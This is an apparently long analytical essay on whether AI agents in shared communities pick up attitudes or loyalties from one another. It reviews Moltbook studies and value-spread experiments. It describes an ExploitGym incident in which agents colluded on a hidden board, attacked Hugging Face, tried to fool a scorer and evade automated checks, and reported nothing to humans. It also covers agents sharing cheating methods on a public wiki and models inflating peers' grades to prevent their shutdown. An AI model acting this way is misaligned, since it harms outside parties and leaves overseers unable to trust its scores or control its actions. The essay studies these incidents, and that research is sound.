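In February, a craze for creating tokens flooded the site with blocks of code, which made up 57% of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data. In forums that had nothing to do with tokens, agents wrote 886 posts about the flood, 305 of them complaints. Half of the forums that discussed the flood without being flooded themselves also produced complaints. Feng and colleagues interpreted this as agents enforcing a norm. They may be right, but an agent could object to a feed full of code without sharing any expectation with its neighbours. The rule was also about spam, not how to talk about people.

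They also found that quarrels spread. When a post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments were antagonistic, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was antagonistic, the antagonistic share of later comments rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. This looks much like the lunch-table conversations Eder recorded, where the first reply set the direction for the rest. But some subjects start arguments anywhere, and a post about a rigged token sale might draw ten angry comments from agents that hadn't read each other's comments.

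Feng and colleagues' most worrying result is that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote less like the personality their owner had given them after their most upvoted post than before it. Average similarity to that personality fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers concluded that approval pulls agents away from their assigned roles.

There are other explanations. Agents that stayed active for a week drifted away from their descriptions anyway, and posts made after a big success always come later. An agent that joined the token craze would also appear to have abandoned its personality, however many votes it received. A comparison with similar agents that had no popular post would have helped. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises the drift as a move from assigned roles towards broader behaviour learned in training. If so, the agents were losing the characters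 their owners gave them and returning to the model's own habits, which could happen without any influence from other agents.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They defined socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any drift it would have shown alone. By that standard they found very little. Agents ignored the votes their posts received and didn't adapt to the agents they talked to. What an agent wrote about seemed to depend on its model or its first instructions. No agent stayed influential for long, and the vocabulary kept changing instead of settling into a shared language.

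The two studies reach different conclusions about whether agents respond to votes, but both sets of measurements could be correct. An agent can move away from its assigned personality without moving towards whatever earned it votes. If that happened, Feng and colleagues recorded real drift but attributed it to the wrong cause.

The conversations were shallow. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, 89% of comments replied directly to a post, and fewer than one in a thousand reached the second level of replies or deeper. Only 4% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions. About one agent in seven showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group. In one such group, 136 accounts posted the same command for creating tokens 2,411 times. Agents on Moltbook rarely had the several turns that Eder's pupils needed to talk each other into a judgement.

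But a post can influence an agent that never replies to it. The refund agents read the "time-wasters" note in the morning and go straight to their calls, so a study of replies would find no interaction. Shallow threads are therefore good evidence against the lunch-table mechanism but much weaker evidence against the notes-board mechanism.

Very few accounts wrote about agents as a group with its own interests. Cha and Kim examined 1,706 posts for strong claims of this kind. A claim counted as strong if the account spoke for AI agents as a class and also did at least two of the following: described a shared situation, set agents apart from others such as humans or AI companies, or said what agents are owed. Only 26 of 227 accounts made any such claims. Two accounts made 44% of them, and five made 62%. A visitor could easily have assumed that those five spoke for the whole community.

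Cha and Kim admit they can't tell a campaigning agent from one whose owner told it to write that way. Their count is also uncertain, because when a second language model rechecked 50 of the posts the first had labelled as strong claims, it gave only 19 of them the same label.

Lai and colleagues, whose study appeared in September, are the only researchers cited here who questioned the agents' owners. They tracked 30,076 regularly active agents over nearly five months and measured how varied each agent's writing was. On their scale, 0 means identical texts and about 0.89 is typical of two unrelated Reddit posts. Within a single week, a Reddit user's posts averaged 0.79 and an agent's averaged 0.49. The agents' average fell by about 0.013 a week during their first month.

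If the agents had been absorbing each other's opinions, one would expect them to become more alike. Their similarity rose by only 0.002 a week, and the effect was uncertain when Lai and colleagues compared older and newer agents in the same week. Mostly, each agent repeated itself more. However, agents could come to share a low opinion of people while still writing about quite different subjects.

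Lai and colleagues also interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. One owner said he had been "looking for something weird to happen", and another didn't much care what his agent wrote as long as it collected votes. A third noticed that his agent kept responding to the same things, so he gave it a broader subject. Of the 53 owners surveyed, 50 had changed their agent's setup, and about two thirds made changes at least weekly. The survey covered only owners of fairly distinctive agents, who may adjust them more than most owners do. Still, when an agent on Moltbook starts posting differently, a change made by its owner is an obvious possible cause, and none of the studies based on posts alone can rule it out.

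### When a role guides what an agent does

Even if the sceptics are right that every hostile post on Moltbook is role play, the posts might still not be harmless, because a model playing a character produces the character's actions in the same way as its sentences. If a refund agent writes as a weary clerk and, in that role, asks a caller for a second photograph of her kettle, she has to take it whether or not the agent feels anything about her. Astral Codex Ten raised the question of whether an agent that portrays itself faithfully enough ends up with a true self, but the effect on the caller doesn't depend on the answer.

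This reply works only if an agent carries the role from the place where it adopted it to the place where it serves someone. In one small example, an agent carried a role the other way, from its work to the forum Moltbook. Its job included reminding an Indonesian family to pray five times a day. On Moltbook, it offered an Islamic perspective on another agent's post about being moved to a new model, and told an agent who felt it had a sister that Islamic law would probably recognise the relationship. Astral Codex Ten suggested that the agent's work had put it in an Islamic frame of mind, at least until its context changed. The worry about contempt is that agents will bring attitudes from the forum to their work, and data made up of posts and comments can't show whether they do.

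Whether role-played contempt for humans could carry over into an agent's work depends on where the role is stored. If an owner writes the contempt into SOUL.md, OpenClaw loads the same file when the agent answers the owner's email. If the agent picked it up from a post, it may disappear when the session ends. This is a problem for sceptics, because the cause they emphasise, the owner's file, is the one most likely to affect the agent's work. It is also a problem for people who worry about peer communities, because in that case peers did not cause the contempt.

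An agent that can edit its own SOUL.md could make a passing influence last. Wilson and colleagues didn't let any of their agents edit the file, because earlier reports described agents whose personalities had drifted, sometimes into hostility.

To make the reply convincing, someone would have to compare agents that had read a forum full of complaints with agents that hadn't, and find that the first group treated clients worse, not just that it wrote about them more rudely. Laboratory experiments on attitude change have tried parts of this.

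It would also matter whether the difference remained once the complaints were no longer in the prompt. If it didn't, someone whose assistant browses Moltbook at night and starts the morning with an empty context would have little to worry about. The refund callers would still be affected, because the shop puts the notes board back in the prompt before every call.

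## The view that loyalty to other agents is the greater danger

An agent may treat people badly because it cares more about what other agents want, even if it has no low opinion of people. If so, people who argue over whether agents mean their insults are missing the larger risk, because an agent could neglect its clients while describing them politely or hardly thinking about them at all.

Suppose one of the forty refund agents is halfway through a call about a broken kettle when a colleague posts on the notes board that it needs help clearing its queue. The agent puts the caller on hold for ten minutes to help. It has nothing against the caller, whom it describes in its notes as patient and clearly in the right. A week later it notices that the same colleague has been closing claims without reading them, but it doesn't tell the shop because the shop might switch the colleague off.

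This is *displaced loyalty*, in which an agent comes to give other agents' goals more weight than those of its clients or principal. The caller waits just as long as if the agent despised her. The shop could distinguish loyalty from contempt by looking at calls taken when no colleague needs anything, since a contemptuous agent would still treat refund callers badly and a merely loyal one would treat them well. Deleting the "time-wasters" note might help with contempt, but it wouldn't shorten the caller's wait if loyalty were the cause.

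### A message board that OpenAI didn't plan

The most serious known case of agents siding with each other happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but some found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

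*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how these agents dealt with each other. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

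The main board began when an agent that had worked for hours on a task that turned out to be impossible posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they set out to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn there how the scoring program worked.

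Newcomers needed little persuading to join in. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its reasoning, and many others were just as excited. Another saw a large group at work and wondered which part of the project it should join. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face took off, and more than 90% of them quickly took part. Agents that arrived during the attack joined even faster.

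Experienced agents passed knowledge to newer ones. The agent that started the board was running low on its budget, the amount of work it could do before its run ended. When an agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, the founder sent it a file of notes. This successor then handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the successor, either directly or through other agents.

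### The rules of the board

Within days the agents had rules for sharing work. An agent could "own" a job, post HOLD to ask others to wait, post STOP, or VETO a proposal. In one case, a file that a team relied on disappeared, and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to post it, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked for a precedent, found that another agent had once waited a while before stepping in, and announced a countdown. Nobody objected, so it posted the copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

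The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

Some of these conventions may not have spread from agent to agent. When the board became crowded, two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second apparently didn't know about the first. Most of the agents were copies of one model facing the same problem, so they could easily have had the same idea. But another agent later looked at a colleague's mailbox and copied it, which is better evidence that agents were learning from each other.

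Agents also treated the rules as a source of permission. One agent had obtained login credentials for an outside company's service and considered whether to use them. It noted that no HOLD was in force and that nothing on the board forbade it. Neither the company nor OpenAI had agreed to this, but the agent treated its colleagues' silence as permission. Similarly, a refund agent might check the notes board, but not the shop's policy, to see whether it may cut off long calls.

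### Asking agents to give up their own tasks

Some of the board's experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task, for example by ending its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer.

The recruiters could be pushy. One agent promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective", but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the answer to its task and the scorer would fail it anyway. The other agent added that the information "saves hundreds" and ended its message with "please honor commit". The reluctant agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have decided to go through with the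 experiment.

A second agent had a very large budget left and worried that stopping would help the team but end its own chance. The others told it to sacrifice itself, and it agreed, reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero.

Not every agent gave in. The one that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but called it off minutes before submitting because it decided the danger to its own task was too great.

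These exchanges sound a lot like human appeals to duty, but the sacrifices are poor evidence that the agents cared much about each other, because a small amount of concern would have been enough. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of passing, and that sacrificing itself would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. On average, it would give up a hundredth of a pass and the others would gain three passes between them. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse, but one that gave each colleague's success just over one three-hundredth of the weight it gave its own would accept. The sacrifices are still good evidence that the agents gave some weight to each other's success.

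### What the agents thought they owed outsiders

Many of the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and not Hugging Face's systems. A few held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, and another carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

In one case, an agent protected someone by consulting other agents on the board. It had found a way to send email and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the others for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be unwanted and would amount to social engineering (tricking a person into giving something away). The first agent obeyed. The name on the veto matches that of the agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers, so the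 agent that objected to bothering a researcher may also have enabled the attack on the company.

Perhaps the agents had more scruples about a person they could picture than about a company's computers. They may also have learned in training that misleading emails are wrong, without learning to apply the idea more widely. Either way, the veto is hard to explain if the agents had no regard for people. The request for permission also shows how far the board had become their authority, since the agent asked its colleagues, not OpenAI, whether it could write to the researcher.

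Another agent explained its decision to keep attacking: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The first reason, that the task is impossible, would also apply to an agent working alone. The second is about other agents, but it isn't quite loyalty. People who drive at 80 because everybody else does aren't doing it for the other drivers. An agent may copy its peers because their behavior makes an action seem normal or because it wants to help them, and this remark better fits an agent that saw the action as normal.

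The investigators also had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and tag every motive they found. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
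| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The same analysis assigned each agent one main motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30. At most ten or so could have joined mainly to help their peers, yet Wijk and colleagues give a general inclination to help peers as one of the main reasons agents joined. The tags could understate this motive, since an agent that takes helping for granted might not write it down, and better information about the scorer would have helped the whole board. But on these figures, far more agents joined mainly to understand the scorer than to help their peers.

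A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents, fewer than one in 200, considered reporting what was going on to a human, and none did. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another asked itself, "We can notify? No user." Some agents raised the alarm on the board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after seeing a private key where it shouldn't have been. Some also tried to evade oversight, though mostly oversight from automated checks rather than from people.

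The agents' silence would be much stronger evidence of loyalty if OpenAI had given them a reporting button and they had still kept quiet. They had no user to talk to and no obvious way of reporting anything, and none of those that considered reporting looked for one. Their situation therefore differed from that of the police officers at Charing Cross, who risked ridicule if they objected to a colleague's behavior but had managers they could go to.

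### How far to trust this account

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to do most of the analysis. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so they might have made the board seem better organised or better intentioned than it was. The investigators didn't have time to check the motive tags closely.

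The investigators also couldn't run the research model themselves, so they couldn't test what it would have done without a board. The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, who objected that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they investigate.

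Because written reasoning can be incomplete, readers should probably trust the counts of who joined and when more than any account of why.

### The German wiki

Agents had already done something similar that spring. Between late May and early July, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website about programming, as a message board. Nolan reports that they made more than 15,000 edits, many of which shared ways to cheat on the tests OpenAI was giving them. The agents carried on after a moderator began deleting the pages.

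Willison (2026) suggests in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents left each other answers simply to finish on time, since their messages imply that their tasks had a time limit. The agents also may not have thought of themselves as much of a group. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they used 3,700 different names but called themselves a "swarm" in only three posts. Fortune (2026) later reported that the researchers who discovered the episode had found more sites, and that one researcher thought the agents had been even more persistent in finding ways to collude than the first report suggested.

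The moderator was the person these agents inconvenienced most directly. One of them warned the others that a "wiki cleanup/deletion sweep appears active", as if no person were behind it. The agent didn't insult the moderator, but it showed no sign of having considered that somebody was spending an afternoon cleaning up after it.

### No reports of contempt

None of these accounts reports contempt for people, on either the Hugging Face board or the wiki. The anger Wijk and colleagues describe was aimed at other agents. One agent, for instance, found that somebody had changed its work despite a HOLD and decided the culprit must be reckless or malicious.

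This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody seems to have searched for insults or low opinions of people. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, but these were for other things, such as helping peers, deceiving humans and alerting humans. A few sour remarks about OpenAI's staff could easily have gone unnoticed among 70,000 messages. The wiki posts would be easier to check, since the researchers published their data and Willison turned it into a searchable database.

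The agents also had no clients to complain about, since they were dealing with a test, a scorer and a company's servers. The two incidents show that agents can harm people without any reported contempt, but they can't show whether agents that serve the public would develop contempt.

### A taste for text written by AI

Agents could also favour each other without exchanging messages. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which Laurito and colleagues published in the journal PNAS in 2025, tested whether language models prefer things that a language model has described. The experiment used 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, each with one description by a person and one by each of five models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders.

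The models usually picked the text written by a model. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues warned that if such models make economic decisions, they could discriminate against humans in general.

If this were favouritism towards one's own kind, one might expect each model to like its own writing best. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether models gave their own text any extra preference, after adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was and how readily each model chose model-written text. Models chose their own product descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' 77.5%. Across all three sets of items, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, which could well be chance. The experiment would very probably have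 detected a preference of five points, but it provides little evidence about one below three.

Żatuchin concludes that the models share a preference for a certain kind of writing. This is different from loyalty, since a model could have that preference without knowing or caring who wrote the text. The five models are also old now, so the size of the effect may have changed.

People could still lose out. Suppose two customers have broken kettles of the same model, and one writes to the shop herself while the other has an AI assistant write for him. If the refund agents find the assistant's letter more convincing, they may ask only her for a photograph. The agents would then be favouring customers who use AI over those who don't.

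### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes behavior closer to loyalty. In its experiments, a model could act to protect another model, and all the models tested did so at least some of the time, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one example from Fortune (2026), models asked to grade others raised the marks of poor performers to keep them from being shut down.

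Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the study, told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention preserving peers. Protecting another model also didn't help the models do what the user had asked, whereas the Hugging Face agents usually had something to gain from cooperating.

The models protected even peers that they recognised as uncooperative. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%, though typical rates were lower. The preference for cooperative peers looks like loyalty or reciprocity. The protection of uncooperative ones suggests something broader, such as a general reluctance to let any AI model be shut down, or imitation of the many stories of machines rescuing each other.

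Suppose the shop uses one agent to check another's work, and replaces any agent that wrongly rejects more than one claim in 20. An inspecting agent that wants to spare a colleague could mark a few wrong rejections as correct. Even if it thought highly of the callers, they wouldn't get their money, and the managers would see a good score.

### Loyalty or the test itself

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face incident depends much less on loyalty. In its technical report, OpenAI blames impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from peers that led agents away from their goals. It also describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

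There is good evidence that impossible tasks drew the agents to the board. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. If loyalty had drawn the agents in, more of those with solvable tasks would probably have joined.

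But an agent with a solvable task might have finished before it found the board. The 93% figure shows more about which agents looked for a way out than about how they behaved once they were in contact with other agents.

Agents also broke rules before they started messaging each other. On 8 May an agent in training couldn't reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, and it tried to break through the restrictions by itself. The first message OpenAI found dates from four days later, when an agent asked whether anyone had a missing file. It asked other agents because it wanted the file and they might have it.

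Training may also have contributed to the collusion. OpenAI teaches its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. In at least one training run that helped produce the research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing became much more common as training went on. Other companies also want agents that cooperate. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive wasn't very surprised by the collusion, and that his company's site has a shared board where people can set their agents to work together.

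This explains where a habit of helping other agents might come from, but it doesn't make the habit harmless. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents shared what they learned even when it did nothing for their own task, and that almost none bargained for something in return. The researchers didn't notice any agents taking the group's help while leaving the common work to others, as an agent interested only in its own score would have done.

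The incentives were probably the main cause, since they brought the agents to the board and gave them their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. The agents' willingness to help each other was a weaker motive, but it made them far more effective, because hundreds of them took on work that was of little use to themselves. The incident doesn't show that the agents had come to put other agents ahead of people. That would require evidence that the same agents respected Hugging Face's interests when they were alone, and the behaviour of the agent of 8 May suggests they might not have.

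Agents that pay refunds aren't likely to attack another company, and ordinary deployments like theirs also have protections that this test lacked. OpenAI says that a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

The agents could still have an impossible task, such as meeting the shop's six-minute target for refund calls. Suppose one morning an agent, trying to be useful, writes on the board that dropped calls don't count towards the average, and its colleagues thank it. By Friday, agents are cutting off refund callers after five minutes, though none of them has written anything rude about the callers on the board.

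## Whether agents take up attitudes from one another and act on them

The note about "time-wasters" can lose a caller her refund only if a second agent picks up the attitude, still has it when she rings, and lets it affect the call. People who expect agents to become contemptuous think all three could happen. Those who compare the notes board to a police canteen doubt the last step, and those who see only role play doubt that there is much of an attitude to pick up. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each step, but usually with different agents and almost never with an attitude towards the people agents serve.

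### Agreement that nobody planned

Groups of agents can settle on a shared habit without a leader. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with a naming game. In the standard version, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs, and each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five games but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

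Matches were rare at first, but an agent that had just matched tended to repeat the letter, so popular letters became more popular. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, while the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Nobody could have predicted the winning letter by testing agents one at a time. When the only choices were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, but they reacted unevenly to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. By the third game M had a small lead, which grew as more agents met others who played M. A shop that tested a single agent and found it neutral about refund callers could miss such a bias, because it would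 appear only after the agents had dealt with each other.

Flint Ashery and her co-authors then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to convert the rest. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the majority was using. The 2% result came from a group of 48, where one such agent was enough. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%. Among the forty refund agents, 2% to 67% would be between one and 27 agents.

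Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training text and act out its usual ending. The team answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked several models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. An agent that believes this should stick with the first letter that works, so different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. Memorisation also does not easily explain why groups that had already agreed switched because a few agents held out.

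That explains well how the agreement came about, but letters are still a poor stand-in for attitudes, because neither Q nor M is kinder or more accurate than the other. The agents also earned points for matching, whereas a refund agent earns nothing by agreeing that callers are time-wasters, and its training may push it against doing so.

### How much of a value gets through

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, used values that agents might have more reason to resist. They took 56 of them from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire in psychology, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each. An agent read five other agents' answers before giving its own. Some of the five had prompts that made them endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores:

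y = βx̄ + c + ε

Here x̄ is the average score of the answers the agent read, y is the agent's own score, c is a constant and ε is the error. The slope, β, is the agent's susceptibility. An agent with a β of 0 ignores its peers, and one with a β of 1 changes its score as much as their average changes. If β is 0.5 and the peers' average falls from 8 to 4, the agent's own score should fall by about two points.

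Averaged over all the values, β was 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, which means the agents moved about a third to three fifths as far as their peers had. None of these models is recent, and newer ones may differ.

The choice of value mattered even more than the choice of model. On Qwen3-8B, three values that the researchers picked to represent high, medium and low susceptibility had slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. Values concerned with other people's welfare were the most resistant group, with an average slope of 0.45 against 0.56 overall, which is mildly reassuring for the people agents serve. "Detachment" spread easily, but in Schwartz's survey it means detachment from worldly concerns rather than coldness towards people, so its spread is weak evidence of how an agent would treat the people it serves.

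A second measure, system susceptibility, tracks how much of a change reaches the end of a chain of agents:

SS = the average, over the final agents, of |y_pert − y_base| / Δ

The numerator is the difference between a final agent's score with the disturbance (y_pert) and without it (y_base). Δ is the size of the change at the agent where the disturbance started. If that agent's score drops by five points and the final agents' scores drop by one on average, SS is 0.2.

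Changes to values with a high β persisted through successive layers of agents, while changes to values with a low β soon faded. If each step multiplied the change by the same β, a value with a β of 0.98 would keep about 94% of the change after three steps, and one with a β of 0.28 would keep about 2%.

The change also had a large effect when it began in an agent that many others read, while an agent that read many unaffected peers passed on less of it. Both factors apply to the shop's notes board. A rude note there reaches all forty agents, but they may read it among two dozen notes about couriers and discount codes.

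Five agents that supported a value in different ways influenced the sixth more than five that gave nearly identical answers, even when the average score was about the same. Forty copies of one model repeating "time-wasters" might therefore have less influence than three notes with different stories about a bad caller.

The obvious weakness is that each agent answered right after reading five answers to the same question, so it may have been copying, and a copied answer needn't last beyond the question. Liu and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which one agent planned a piece of writing, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner was told to favour a certain value, yet almost all of the effect remained in the final text. But the drafter was supposed to follow the plan, so the result may not apply to a refund agent, which isn't supposed to follow its colleagues'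 opinions of the callers.

### One agent working on another

Someone might also try to change an agent's mind on purpose. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, paired agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. One agent played a respondent from an American social survey, and the other had instructions to make that person's beliefs more extreme over 30 turns of conversation. Every five turns, the researchers asked the first agent how important the belief was, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence or go to war for the belief.

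All the measures rose compared with neutral conversations on the same subject, although support for violent protest fell at first and was only slightly higher than in the neutral conversations after about ten turns. The influencer did better when it built on something the target already cared about than when it promoted a belief the target considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Closely related beliefs also shifted. Criticising the people on the other side produced the largest increases in time and in acceptance of violence, but had less effect on how coldly the target felt towards opponents.

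If this carries over to the refund shop, a rude note would do the most harm to an agent that already leans towards the view expressed in the note, such as one whose instructions warn of refund fraud on every page.

A chatbot's statement that it would go to war over the benefits of retirement is hard to interpret, and small models change their answers easily. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their position on a controversial question, then asked again later. Llama 3.1 8B switched sides and kept its new position in 87% of trials without any persuasive tactic, and in 66% to 81% of trials with one, so the tactics seem to have made it less likely to change its answer. Seckin and colleagues compared their targets with a control group on the same model, so random switching does not explain their result, but an answer that changes this easily is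 hardly a belief.

### Groups that start out wrong

A study with longer conversations, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), found little change in individual agents. It gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of people who had answered the World Values Survey. The agents talked in pairs about subjects such as the retirement age and automation in shops. Each had about six conversations and kept a summary of each one in memory. A language model then rated each agent on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to self-expression.

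The researchers compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history. By their strict measure, 1.9% of the agents drifted when GPT-4o played them, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B. Yet the groups ended up looking quite unlike the people they were supposed to represent:

| Share of agents | As assigned | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
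| Traditional and survival-oriented | 10% | 18% | 37% | 39% |
| Moderate on both scales | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |

This happened because the models were bad at playing their parts, not because a culture grew out of the agents' conversations. More than half of the agents had failed to express their assigned values in the first two conversations, before their peers could have had much influence. Two of the three models did much better when the researchers removed details such as age, job and religion and left only the values.

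The drift figures may be a little low because an agent's first two conversations count on both sides of the comparison. Those conversations make up about a third of an average history, so the overlap would hide part of any later change. Still, drift would have to be many times larger to account for the difference between the groups and the survey.

So forty agents in the shop could share a low opinion of refund callers on their first morning because the model already tends toward that opinion. Deleting notes wouldn't help much in that case. Moltbook fits this explanation fairly well, since Xu and colleagues found that the negative share of agents' judgments about humans stayed between 40% and 46% in the period they studied and did not rise as agents read more of each other's posts.

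### The claim that closed societies must decay

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim, arguing that a society of agents that keeps learning only from itself will inevitably become less safe.

Their argument treats safe behaviour as a target, π*, which gives the right probability to everything a model might write. In each round the agents write text and then train on it. If nobody outside corrects them, everything they know about the target comes from the previous round, and a theorem called the data processing inequality says that this knowledge can't grow:

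I(π*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π*; Θₜ)

Θₜ is the state of the agents after round t, and I is the amount of information that state carries about the target. Rare kinds of safe behaviour disappear first. If one reply in a thousand, on average, is a tactful refusal of some unusual request, and the agents write a thousand replies, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains such a refusal, in which case training on those replies does nothing to preserve it.

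The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. A quantity that can't grow may still stay the same, so the decline depends on the further assumption that behaviour missing from the training text fades. The theorem also applies only to a closed system. The paper uses Moltbook as an example of one, but people there write their agents' personalities and tell them what to post. The refund shop is even less closed, since its agents hear from customers all day and don't train on their notes.

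The accompanying experiment is more useful. It ran two systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. In the first, the agents retrained on questions they set each other, and the harmfulness of their replies to hostile prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second, the agents only talked and saved summaries to memory, much as the refund agents do. Their resistance to hostile prompts fell more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster, perhaps because the summaries passed on mistakes. The paper reports no comparison with agents whose memory held as much text from another source, so the length of the memory could be part of the cause. The experiment also didn't measure the agents' attitudes toward anyone.

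### An experiment on overworked agents

Agents may also change their attitudes because of the work itself, as Lipsky thought public employees did. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall, Imas and Nguyen describe how they told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four that processed text. The agent had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things independently:

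| What varied | Versions |
|---|---|
| The work | The manager accepted the summary quickly, with specific feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why |
| The pay | Equal, unequal by performance, unequal by coin flip, or higher for a system that a human operated |
| The manager | Respectful or curt |
| The stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

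Each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey covered redistribution, inequality, unions, merit, what companies owe to AI, and whether the system was legitimate. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces about their experience.

Agents that had gone through the repeated rejections had less faith in the system. The shift was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale, and largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, but the other two models didn't. In the tweets and opinion pieces, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished the overworked agents from the rest.

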